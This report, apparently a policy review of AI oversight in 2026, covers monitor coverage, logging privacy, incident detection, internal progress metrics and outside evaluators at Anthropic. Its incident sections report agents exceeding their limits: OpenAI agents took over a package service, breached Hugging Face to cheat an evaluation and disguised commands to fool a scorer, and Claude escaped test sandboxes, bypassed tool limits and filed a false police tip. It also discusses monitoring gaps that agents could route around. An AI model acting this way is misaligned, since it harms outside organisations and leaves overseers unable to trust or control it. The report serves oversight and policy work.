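- Anthropic and Google sign some of the intermediate output that a model produces during a task. Their own servers can then detect changes when a customer's software sends it back. A regulator can't use these signatures to establish independently what the model did.
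- Providers offer tools that test a model and report the score, but they don't sign the results. Whoever runs the test could leave out a bad score or test a different model. OpenAI's tool, which counted towards the rating, was also due to shut down on 30 November 2026.
- Models can cite the documents they used, but the model writes the citations itself, and nothing protects them from tampering.

The remaining one gives access to models' written reasoning.

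Outsiders still have no way to check which model produced an answer. Google, Amazon and Nvidia already sell secure hardware that could help, but none of the four providers lets ordinary customers use it to verify a model's answers. Ansari attributes this to the providers' product decisions, so regulation could make such verification available sooner. Mathematical proofs face a technical barrier, because producing one for a frontier model would take far too much computation.

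Ansari also assessed each mechanism against different opponents. Thirteen of the twenty were adequate against a customer with few resources, but only three were adequate against a customer with the resources of a state. None was adequate against a state that runs the model itself, and only three gave even partial protection, because such a state could use its own machines, where the provider has no meters or filters.

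The ratings for developers matter most for overseeing frontier companies. Ansari marked 45 of these 60 ratings "not applicable" because the mechanisms work after training and mostly help a provider watch its customers. When the company being overseen is the provider, it controls most of the tools on the list.

### What a monitor with 99 per cent coverage would miss

Even an honest company's monitor has gaps. In *The Two Boundaries*, McCann (2026) argues that "observation is not governance", partly because small gaps add up. If a monitor has an independent 1 per cent chance of missing each action, the chance that it records all n actions is 0.99ⁿ.

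| Actions | Chance that the monitor records all of them | Chance that it misses at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1% |
| 100 | 37% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 99.996% |

McCann, who works for the software company Mashin, concludes that 99 per cent coverage is not enough for agents, which often take hundreds or thousands of actions in one task.

The arithmetic is correct, but it only gives the chance that the monitor misses at least one step. An overseer may care more about whether a harmful project could escape notice altogether. If the project needs 100 steps, the chance that the monitor misses every one is 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. Even for a project of three steps, it is one in a million. On McCann's assumptions, a long harmful project would almost certainly leave evidence.

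A reviewer still has to recognise the evidence. Suppose that each recorded step looks suspicious to the reviewer only 2 per cent of the time, again independently. The chance of catching a given step is then 0.99 × 0.02, or 1.98 per cent, and the chance of catching the project within 100 steps is about 86 per cent. That may be good enough for an investigation afterwards, but the reviewer would have an even chance of noticing only after about 35 steps, when the harm might already be done.

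Independence is the weakest assumption, because gaps tend to cluster. A company might forget to install logging on a whole machine or for a particular tool. Suppose that 1 per cent of tasks run on machines with no logging and that the monitor records everything else. Average coverage is still 99 per cent, but a task of 100 actions now has a 99 per cent chance of a complete record and a 1 per cent chance of no record. McCann's 37 per cent would greatly understate the first chance, and 10⁻²⁰⁰ would greatly understate the second.

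Gaps in monitoring do more harm if the agent's route depends on where they are. In an example from McCann, a filter checks an agent's outgoing emails for sensitive data, but nobody monitors its web browser, which can also send data out. An agent that always used the browser would escape the filter, however high the average coverage. The calculation also uses the share of pathways a monitor covers, which equals the share of actions it covers only if the agent uses all the pathways equally often.

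Some harms take only one action, such as deleting a database that has no backup or sending a model's weights to a stranger, so the long-project argument doesn't apply to them. If a company's agents took 10,000 potentially irreversible actions a year, a monitor with 99 per cent coverage would miss about 100 of them. Even a perfect log wouldn't help much if people read it only after an agent had sent the weights.

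McCann proposes a checkpoint for such actions. To send an email or change a database, the agent's software must submit a request to the checkpoint, which checks the permission, carries out or refuses the action, and records the decision. McCann bases the argument for this design on Rice's theorem (1953), which shows that no algorithm can determine for every possible program whether its behaviour will satisfy a given rule, unless all programs or none satisfy that rule. The checkpoint avoids this problem because it only has to check whether each request has the required permission, not predict what the program will do.

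In a small test on McCann's own system, the checks caused no measurable delay. But McCann accepts that most existing agent software would need rebuilding and that a checkpoint will enforce bad rules if it is given them. A checkpoint would also allow a permitted refund to a dishonest customer, since a permission check can't detect lies. Outsiders would also need a way to confirm that all of a company's agents go through the checkpoint.

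McCann's slogan is therefore right about single, irreversible actions, which need a control that acts before they happen. It is less convincing for long projects that someone has time to stop, provided the gaps don't cluster and someone reads the logs.

### The privacy cost

Complete logs would contain private information, including customers' messages, the contents of documents and the names of the people who approved each step. Ansari compares monitoring individual requests to surveillance of communications, and notes that it is unclear whether existing privacy laws would allow it in the detail that enforcement needs. A user's request may also go to a provider in a second country and run on machines in a third, so several governments could claim authority over the same log. Another concern, which Chan and colleagues discuss, is concentration of power. A company or government that held the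 logs of millions of agents would know a lot about the agents' users.

The simplest remedy is to record less, and OpenTelemetry leaves out instructions, inputs and outputs by default. For systems in production where privacy is a concern, it recommends storing this content separately, with its own access controls, and putting only a reference in the trace. A technician could then investigate a slow response without reading the conversation, while an investigator with permission could open it. The software that Bandara and colleagues propose also avoids private content. It uses temporary, read-only access to check how systems are set up, which can show that a safeguard is switched on but not what the agent did.

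Privacy measures that destroy information conflict with oversight. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024), a survey, recommends activity logs for tracing harmful behaviour, but its privacy measures include not recording inputs and outputs, deleting logs after a time and disabling the classifiers that audit them. Researchers can avoid real users' data entirely by giving agents test tasks, as *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* notes, though these tasks may not resemble what customers ask for.

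AI companies have also studied how people use their models without having staff read the conversations. Anthropic described a system called Clio in December 2024 and used it on a million conversations with Claude. A model summarises each conversation without identifying details, and the software groups similar summaries. Clio then describes each group and drops those with too few users before analysts see the results. It recovered the mix of topics with 94 per cent accuracy in a test on nearly 20,000 invented conversations whose topics the researchers already knew. In September 2025 OpenAI and academic economists published a study of about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, in which automated classifiers sorted the messages and no researcher read them.

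These studies are good at finding patterns across many users. Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts that were producing spam, although no single conversation had looked like a violation. But a method that drops small groups to protect privacy will also drop a rare and dangerous use by one person. Outsiders can't repeat the studies, because only the companies have the conversations.

Agents are harder to study this way. In February 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of close to a million tool calls by its customers' agents. Anthropic could not reliably tell which calls belonged to the same task, so it judged each one in isolation. Each customer could have joined the calls into complete traces, but only for its own agents.

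## How the incidents of 2026 were detected and stopped

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both found that their models had taken unrequested actions on other organisations' computers. Both companies later published dated accounts, so anyone can work out how long it took somebody to act after a record first showed a problem.

### Early warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep them off the internet. The agents could still reach an internal service that supplied software packages. On 12 May 2026, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent that needed a missing file left a note on this service asking other agents to upload the file. Other agents found the note and added their own, so the service became a message board. By 26 May, agents had used the service to reach the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team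 noticed the message board and some of the forbidden internet access, but the activity continued.

On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over the package service. They were taking part in ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the evaluation and to the message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents continued for another week, until they overloaded the service and took it down on 4 July.

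A second alert, on 5 July, led responders to an unauthorised account and other signs of a takeover. They took the service offline, and OpenAI rebuilt it with tighter rules and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. The leaders of the incident response did not yet understand why the message board mattered. On 8 July agents reached the internet again by a different route.

The June alert came one day after the takeover and two weeks before the agents broke into another company. The responders had identified the right evaluation, so faster detection would have made little difference; the failure was in the decision about whether to stop. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

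Other evidence existed before the attack, but OpenAI reviewed it only afterwards. In the reasoning that agents had written out during training, OpenAI found that they had probed forbidden parts of their surroundings more and more often over one of the runs that produced the main model involved. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that training may have accidentally reinforced this behaviour.

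### Hugging Face noticed first

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems to look for information that would help them cheat on the evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who work for the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour.

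Hugging Face already used a language model to separate real threats from the daily noise in its security data. A combination of signals in that data exposed the break-in, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). According to the later timeline relayed in Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company cut off access on 13 July, two days after the agents entered its production systems.

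Hugging Face staff then used AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models they tried first refused, because the log was full of real attack commands and the models' safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which they ran on the company's own machines.

The log recorded what the attacker did but not the attacker's identity. When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it had reported it to the police but still did not know which model was responsible. Agent identifiers would probably not have helped, since the agents were using other people's login credentials.

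OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity on the package service. This activity came from agents attacking OpenAI's own systems and had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with an outside company. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of those credentials. Its own investigation had also found the address of OpenAI's package service and the same outside storage account.

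Neither company could identify the source of the breach from its own records, but they did so within a day by combining them. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face did (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

OpenAI's security team found the agents' activity on OpenAI's systems eleven days after the agents had got out and six days after Hugging Face had shut them out. This timeline supports two accounts of the discovery that seem to conflict. OpenAI's statement of 21 July credited its security team with finding the activity, while ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cites Reuters' sources as saying that the company had no idea what had happened until after the attack was over.

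### Shutting the model down

OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs on 20 July and blocked the evaluation from restarting. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work with the main model's family, an experimental line for internal research, and locked away its weights. On 25 July the company halted all training and use of the model and of others derived from it. It then discovered another version from the same family and had to shut that down on 29 July. A complete inventory of the model's copies and descendants would probably have revealed this version sooner.

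OpenAI has since extended its automated monitoring of agents' written reasoning to training and evaluations. It estimates that the new monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Because OpenAI developed the monitor and had already studied this attack, the estimate is weak evidence of how well the monitor would catch something new. An alert also won't stop an attack if staff decide to let the run continue, as they did in June.

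A new rule on responding to alerts may therefore matter more than the new monitor. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they receive a severe alert about it and can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also working on a system to end an evaluation automatically when nobody responds to an alert.

Any such monitor depends on accurate transcripts, and the agents had worked on ways to falsify theirs to fool the evaluation's automatic scorer. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had disguised some of their commands in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts examined, though always on a small scale. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two findings may cover different runs, but both are good reasons to have software outside the agents' reach write the log.

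### Anthropic's search through old transcripts

Anthropic made a similar disclosure soon after OpenAI's. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described three cases in which Claude had reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic had found them by reviewing saved transcripts.

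This first search missed a fourth case, from January, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Missed Fourth Claude Network Breakout*. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September, at least seven months later. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four cases came from evaluations built by one outside partner. Claude's instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the environment was misconfigured and had access.

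Such searches are hard. If a scanner wrongly flagged only one transcript in a million, searching the 481 million in that headline would produce about 480 false alarms, and staff would have to separate the four real cases from them.

Searching old transcripts can't stop an incident in progress, so Anthropic also built a tool that monitors models in real time for attempts to escape a test environment or unexpected internet access. When it finds either, the tool blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

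On 9 October Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported a broader and milder set of cases. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get round a limit on one of its tools. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency involved.

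Most of these were cases of what Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping, but some were closer to mistakes. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes a run in which Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, had instructions to stop before the final submission of a form. It submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page.

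### The Philadelphia tip

In one case, Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, including one on a police website that collects tips about unsolved murders in Philadelphia. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, it submitted a form there claiming to have seen someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect.

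The instructions barred Claude from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that they did not forbid it to submit forms. A monitor that looked only for escapes from a test environment would probably have missed the false tip, since Claude was supposed to be on the web.

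CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, after 72 days, and stopped the automated testing that had produced it. Anthropic told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The department called the delay "unacceptable".

After Anthropic told the police about the tip, they found it in the website's files, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to investigators (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*). The police did not explain why it had gone to spam. The form's optional name and contact fields were blank, so even an officer who read the tip would have had little reason to connect it with an AI company. Both organisations had records of the event for more than two months, but neither had a reason to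 contact the other until Anthropic reviewed its own, whereas the two organisations in the Hugging Face case compared their records and found the answer in a day.

The spam filter limited the harm more than any AI monitor did. If the tip had reached a detective, the police might have spent weeks on a false lead before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip.

### Cutting off the internet

Anthropic responded to its findings by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension will last until the company can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. Anthropic also moved some public evaluations offline and dropped others.

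A review of records triggered this suspension, which amounts to a conditional moratorium. It is very narrow, because Anthropic can still train models and use them internally. The company that imposed the suspension also decides when the condition is met.

Anthropic tested its new blocking tools on the cases in the October report, and they stopped every one. But the developers knew about those cases, so the test shows only that the same mistakes would be harder to repeat. A better test would use cases the developers had never seen.

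Anthropic had already paused some training after the earlier break-ins. It had also moved some teams to other work and required them to meet security conditions before returning, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Axios stressed that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was stopping development as a whole.

### The June order against two Claude models

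The US government had forced a much more visible stop in June. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday the 12th, Anthropic received an export control order covering Claude Fable 5, released only days earlier, and Claude Mythos 5, a more restricted model for cybersecurity and biology research. The order barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic, from using either model, according to NTD's *Anthropic Abruptly Disables 2 Claude Models After US Bans Use*.

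Anthropic turned both models off for every customer but kept its other models available. B2B News' *Anthropic suspends AI models after US security warning* (2026) quotes the company calling this the "net effect" of the order. Presumably the company had no reliable way to check each user's nationality at short notice.

The stated reason was national security. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. iAfrica reports that the company complied but publicly disagreed with the decision. The suspension lasted several weeks, according to Nolan's account of that summer.

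The government could stop these models quickly because they ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. Anthropic could cut off everyone at once, so the government did not have to find copies or persuade customers. The same order would have achieved much less against a model whose weights anyone could download. The government also used a law about foreign access to address a suspected weakness in a model's safeguards, so Americans who posed no export problem lost access as well.

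### Delays compared

The delays in this table run from the start of each event, or from the model's release in the June case.

| Event | Who noticed first | Record that revealed it | Delay | What was stopped, and by whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents take over OpenAI's package service, 26 June | OpenAI's monitoring tool | Alert about unusual network activity | 1 day | Nothing at first; OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July |
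| Agents attack Hugging Face, 11 July | Hugging Face | Security data sorted by a language model | 2 days or less | The agents' access, by Hugging Face on 13 July |
| The same attack, as seen from OpenAI | OpenAI, with help from Hugging Face | Alert about account activity, then matching credentials | 9 days | The evaluation on 20 July and the model by 25 July, by OpenAI; one more version on 29 July |
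| Claude breaks into an outside system, January | Anthropic | Second search of saved transcripts | At least 7 months | Discovered too late to stop the action |
| Claude sends a false tip to Philadelphia police, 18 July | Anthropic | Review of its tests | 72 days; 81 until police knew | The testing process, then live internet access for internal evaluations, by Anthropic |
| Suspected jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, June | US government, as Anthropic understood it | Report of a way past the safeguards | Days after release | Public access to two models, by Anthropic under a US order |

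The short delays come from security alerts and the longest from searches of old transcripts, partly because the kinds of event differ. Breaking into a network causes unusual activity that security teams have spent decades learning to spot, whereas a false statement in a web form looks like ordinary traffic. A short delay was not enough by itself, because the fastest detection in the table did not lead anyone to stop the agents.

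### Incidents that nobody reported

Half a dozen cases are too few to estimate how often monitoring works. They are also unusual, because most come from evaluations, and in the cybersecurity tests the developers had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. OpenAI found that agents could be over 100 times less likely to attack its infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. This suggests that a typical conversation carries less risk, but customers also run vastly more conversations than developers run tests.

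Nearly all the evidence about detection comes from the companies that had the incidents. Wijk and colleagues did not examine how OpenAI had investigated the attack or check the claims in OpenAI's report. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from Wijk and colleagues' report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. Anthropic withheld the names of most of the organisations in its October report, partly at their request and partly to protect their systems, so outsiders can't ask those organisations what they saw. The Philadelphia case is easier to check because the police searched their own files and published a statement before Anthropic did. Legal duties to report incidents would make the set of known incidents depend less on what companies choose to disclose.

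Nobody can count the incidents that went unnoticed. Anthropic's first search missed one of the four break-ins it now knows about, which shows that such searches can miss serious cases but not how many remain undiscovered. The known cases also had features that helped someone find them, such as an overloaded server, a victim with a good security team, or a transcript that the company had kept. If an agent quietly copied a file to an outside account and the company later deleted the transcript, the case might have had none of these features.

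## Measurements and outside evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies supplied most of what is known about the incidents of 2026, and they are also the main source of information on how fast they build new models. Outsiders can count releases, but a company may have used a model internally for months before releasing it, partly to help build the next one. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published measurements of this internal work, and both have let outside evaluators see evidence that was not public.

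### Anthropic's three measures

In September Anthropic proposed three measures of the pace of development inside a frontier company. The first is the share of AI research done by AI. Claude has led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development since August and has contributed to more than 90 per cent, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026).

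These percentages don't translate directly into speed. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the work would take 74 per cent as long, so research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, Claude's help would also have to make the remaining work about 1.5 times as fast. The index also depends on how Anthropic divides research into tasks and decides who led each one. Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks and still contribute little to the few ideas that matter most.

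The second measure is how well the company oversees its own agents. It has three parts: coverage (how much of the agents' activity the monitors cover), latency (how long the monitors take to react) and the escalation rate (how often they refer something for further review). Anthropic studied more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at the same time. Its monitors blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A separate system examines some records afterwards and flags one or two cases in every 1,000.

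Low rates are reassuring only if the monitors rarely miss violations, and the rates alone can't show that. One way to check is to plant known violations. If the monitors catch 90 of 100 planted violations, and the planted ones resemble real ones, then about one real violation probably gets through for every nine blocked.

The third measure is how the company divides its computing power. In the week from 13 to 20 July, Anthropic used 6 per cent of its research and development compute for safety work, including alignment, interpretability (the study of how models work internally) and evaluation. One week is a short sample, and some research fits more than one category. For example, making a model follow instructions more reliably improves both its safety and its value as a product, so a company could raise the figure by relabelling work.

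METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had planned to check this division of compute during an investigation at Anthropic. Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR reached a conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The 6 per cent figure therefore still comes only from Anthropic.

### Pretraining loss

In November, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure, based on how well models predict text. Models learn to do this in pretraining, where they predict the next token in a very large body of text, before later training turns them into assistants or teaches them to reason at length. The paper disclosed how well OpenAI's models predict text and argued that developers should use such figures to set common limits.

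To measure this, a developer takes text that was not in the training data and records the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next. For n tokens, the loss is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

If the model gave the first token a probability of 50 per cent and the second 25 per cent, the loss is (0.69 + 1.39) / 2, or 1.04. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here about 2.8, which means the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A lower loss means better predictions, but no model can reach zero on ordinary text, because some of what people write is unpredictable.

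OpenAI reports log-perplexity, which is another name for the loss. The perplexities below assume that it uses natural logarithms, as in the formula.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
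| Not yet reached | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown, but probably transformative |

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a measured loss they will not go below until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that read models' written reasoning. This would be a conditional moratorium, with that loss as the trigger. Pachocki does not give a number for the first limit.

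This is urgent because AI plays a growing part in its own development. Pachocki describes how OpenAI's models went quickly from attempting open problems in mathematics to solving one after another, and thinks a similar series of rapid advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027. Alignment and monitoring would probably progress too slowly to keep up.

Developers can measure loss while a model is still training, so using it as the trigger would let them stop a run before it crossed the limit. Gains in training efficiency also weaken a loss limit less than a compute threshold, because a model that reaches the same loss with less computation still hits the limit. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus made a similar point in personal remarks that thezvi quotes.

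### What a loss limit would miss

The biggest gap in a loss limit is that it misses progress made after pretraining. OpenAI acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes models much more capable without lowering their loss. As thezvi points out, OpenAI's own figures show that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss although they were released almost three years apart, so most of the company's progress in that period came from later training and the shift to reasoning models. A loss limit set just below GPT-4's level in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

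GPT-4.5 and the much newer GPT-5.5 also have similar losses. A loss limit strict enough to stop GPT-5.5 would have stopped GPT-4.5 at about the same point, even though GPT-4.5 was far less capable. Developers could also keep improving their models under such a limit by moving computing power from pretraining to later training. Pachocki's proposal partly accounts for this, since it would combine loss with other measurements.

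Comparing loss between companies is also difficult because their tokenisers can split the same text differently. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-byte file equally well, with a total loss of 250 nats. If one model's tokeniser splits the file into 250 tokens, its loss per token is 1.0. If the other's splits it into 300, its loss per token is 0.83, which looks much better. Dividing the total loss by bytes instead gives both models the same score, about 0.36 bits per byte.

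The test text also matters. OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, which outsiders normally cannot use. Microsoft got permission to test its MAI-2 Base model on the same code and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, called this access a special case. The two companies' figures are directly comparable because their models share a tokeniser. An industry-wide limit would need a shared test that stays secret, since a developer who trained on the test text could lower the loss without improving the model in general.

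Nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach, so it is hard to tell how much progress a given drop represents. If it were 0.60, a fall from 0.99 to 0.89 would remove about a quarter of the avoidable loss, while a fall from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half. OpenAI expects smaller improvements to bring larger leaps in ability as models approach the minimum. Limits would then have to be closer together, and measurement errors would matter most at that stage.

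A particular loss is also less closely tied to a particular ability than the table suggests. Pachocki grants that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which level. thezvi adds that many things improve at once between one model and the next, so a lower loss may not have caused the jump in mathematics. But a limit doesn't need a perfect forecast, because if abilities tend to appear unexpectedly as loss falls, developers have a reason to stop and test at agreed intervals, whatever they expect to find.

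thezvi and others called on Anthropic to publish its losses too, although the company has said that it would rather test what models can do. There may also be a legal obstacle. Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public and was in a quiet period until 14 December, and investors could ask why a newly published figure had been missing from its prospectus. Securities law, which is meant to inform investors, may in this case delay information about safety.

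### Evaluators with desks at the company

Someone outside the company has to check figures like these before they can support a binding limit. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit permanent outside evaluators. They would have the same access as the company's own risk-assessment teams and could publish without its editorial control (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). This was the first step of a wider plan to slow development.

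The details took some negotiation. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic later became more open in the talks. METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, permit prompt publication, and disclose any redactions and limits on access.

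On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had started work with company computers, office space and access to internal systems. They can't see customers' data or legally privileged information. They don't normally see the models' architecture, because evaluators may also work for competitors. Anthropic says it will try to share such details when the stakes justify it. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that the six aren't allowed to share what they learn even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

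Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | One narrow investigation at a time | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

METR is in the third tier. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, and can remove only information in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR can object publicly to a redaction without revealing the redacted information. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

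Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything that bears on them, since some of it would help criminals or competitors. It likens the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank doesn't choose its examiners and can't end their visit if it dislikes their findings, whereas Anthropic chooses its evaluators and wrote the terms of their access with them.

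Outsiders with enough access can find weaknesses in a company's monitoring. In a shorter exercise at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that monitored the company's internal agents, as it stood on and before 21 July, and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified the repairs, according to Bot Mutiny. Evaluators who stay at a company could check such repairs.

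### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside measurement so far came from a separate project, which began before the six evaluators moved in. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

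METR's evaluators saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and efficiency, headcount, spending on AI agents, amounts of code written, internal surveys and forecasts of future models. They also held about 15 interviews, which left out particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information altogether. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR did not ask for or receive access to try the unreleased models itself.

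METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Most of the staff on the project shared this view, though they disagreed about some of the evidence.

The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many tests into one scale. Twice the rate here means that the index rises twice as many points in a year. METR's result depended on which models it included and how it drew the trend:

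| Comparison | Current pace relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including recent unreleased ones | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
| The same index under other choices of analysis | 1.1–2.9 |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the acceleration is an artefact of a low starting point. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

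Unreleased models made a clear difference to the estimate. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR dated each model by the day when most employees could use it, so that it could compare unreleased models with public ones. The public first heard of a model finished in July about three or four months later. At double speed, that delay equals six to eight months of progress at the old pace.

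Public data had already shown some signs of acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of it in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. But thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone looking only at public models could still have explained Anthropic's recent record as a single jump followed by ordinary progress.

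### How much of the speed comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025.

OpenAI, by contrast, attributes the steep fall in its loss during 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to automation. The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, since loss measures only pretraining and METR's index covers the finished models. But they do suggest that evidence from one company may not apply to another.

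In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model gave a much higher figure, estimating that it made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered this very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity is not the company's speed. Even if the estimate were right, it could be consistent with a doubling of overall speed. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments to run, and AI makes only the other half 12 times as fast, the whole project goes about 1.8 times as fast.

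Human researchers still direct the work. METR heard that AI mostly helps them and rarely makes important contributions alone, though there were signs that this might soon change. It saw no evidence that a shortage of ideas, compute or data would stop further progress within 12 months. This finding is among the report's most worrying and least certain, since METR changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times as it learned more.

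The overall estimate could be too high or too low. AECI consists mainly of tasks with easily checked answers, and AI may be improving more slowly at messier work. The tests are also becoming too easy to separate the best models. But METR saw hints that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful models became in practice.

### What Anthropic had told the public

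METR could also compare what Anthropic published with the company's confidential information. In its August risk report, Anthropic estimated that AI had less than doubled the speed of its research. According to Brinsa, a confidential version gave a central estimate just below a factor of two and described a higher true figure as plausible. Using figures from that version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold acceleration.

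"Less than two" and "roughly two" are both defensible descriptions of 1.97, but would give readers very different impressions. METR found that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models available on 15 July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research.

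### The redacted evidence

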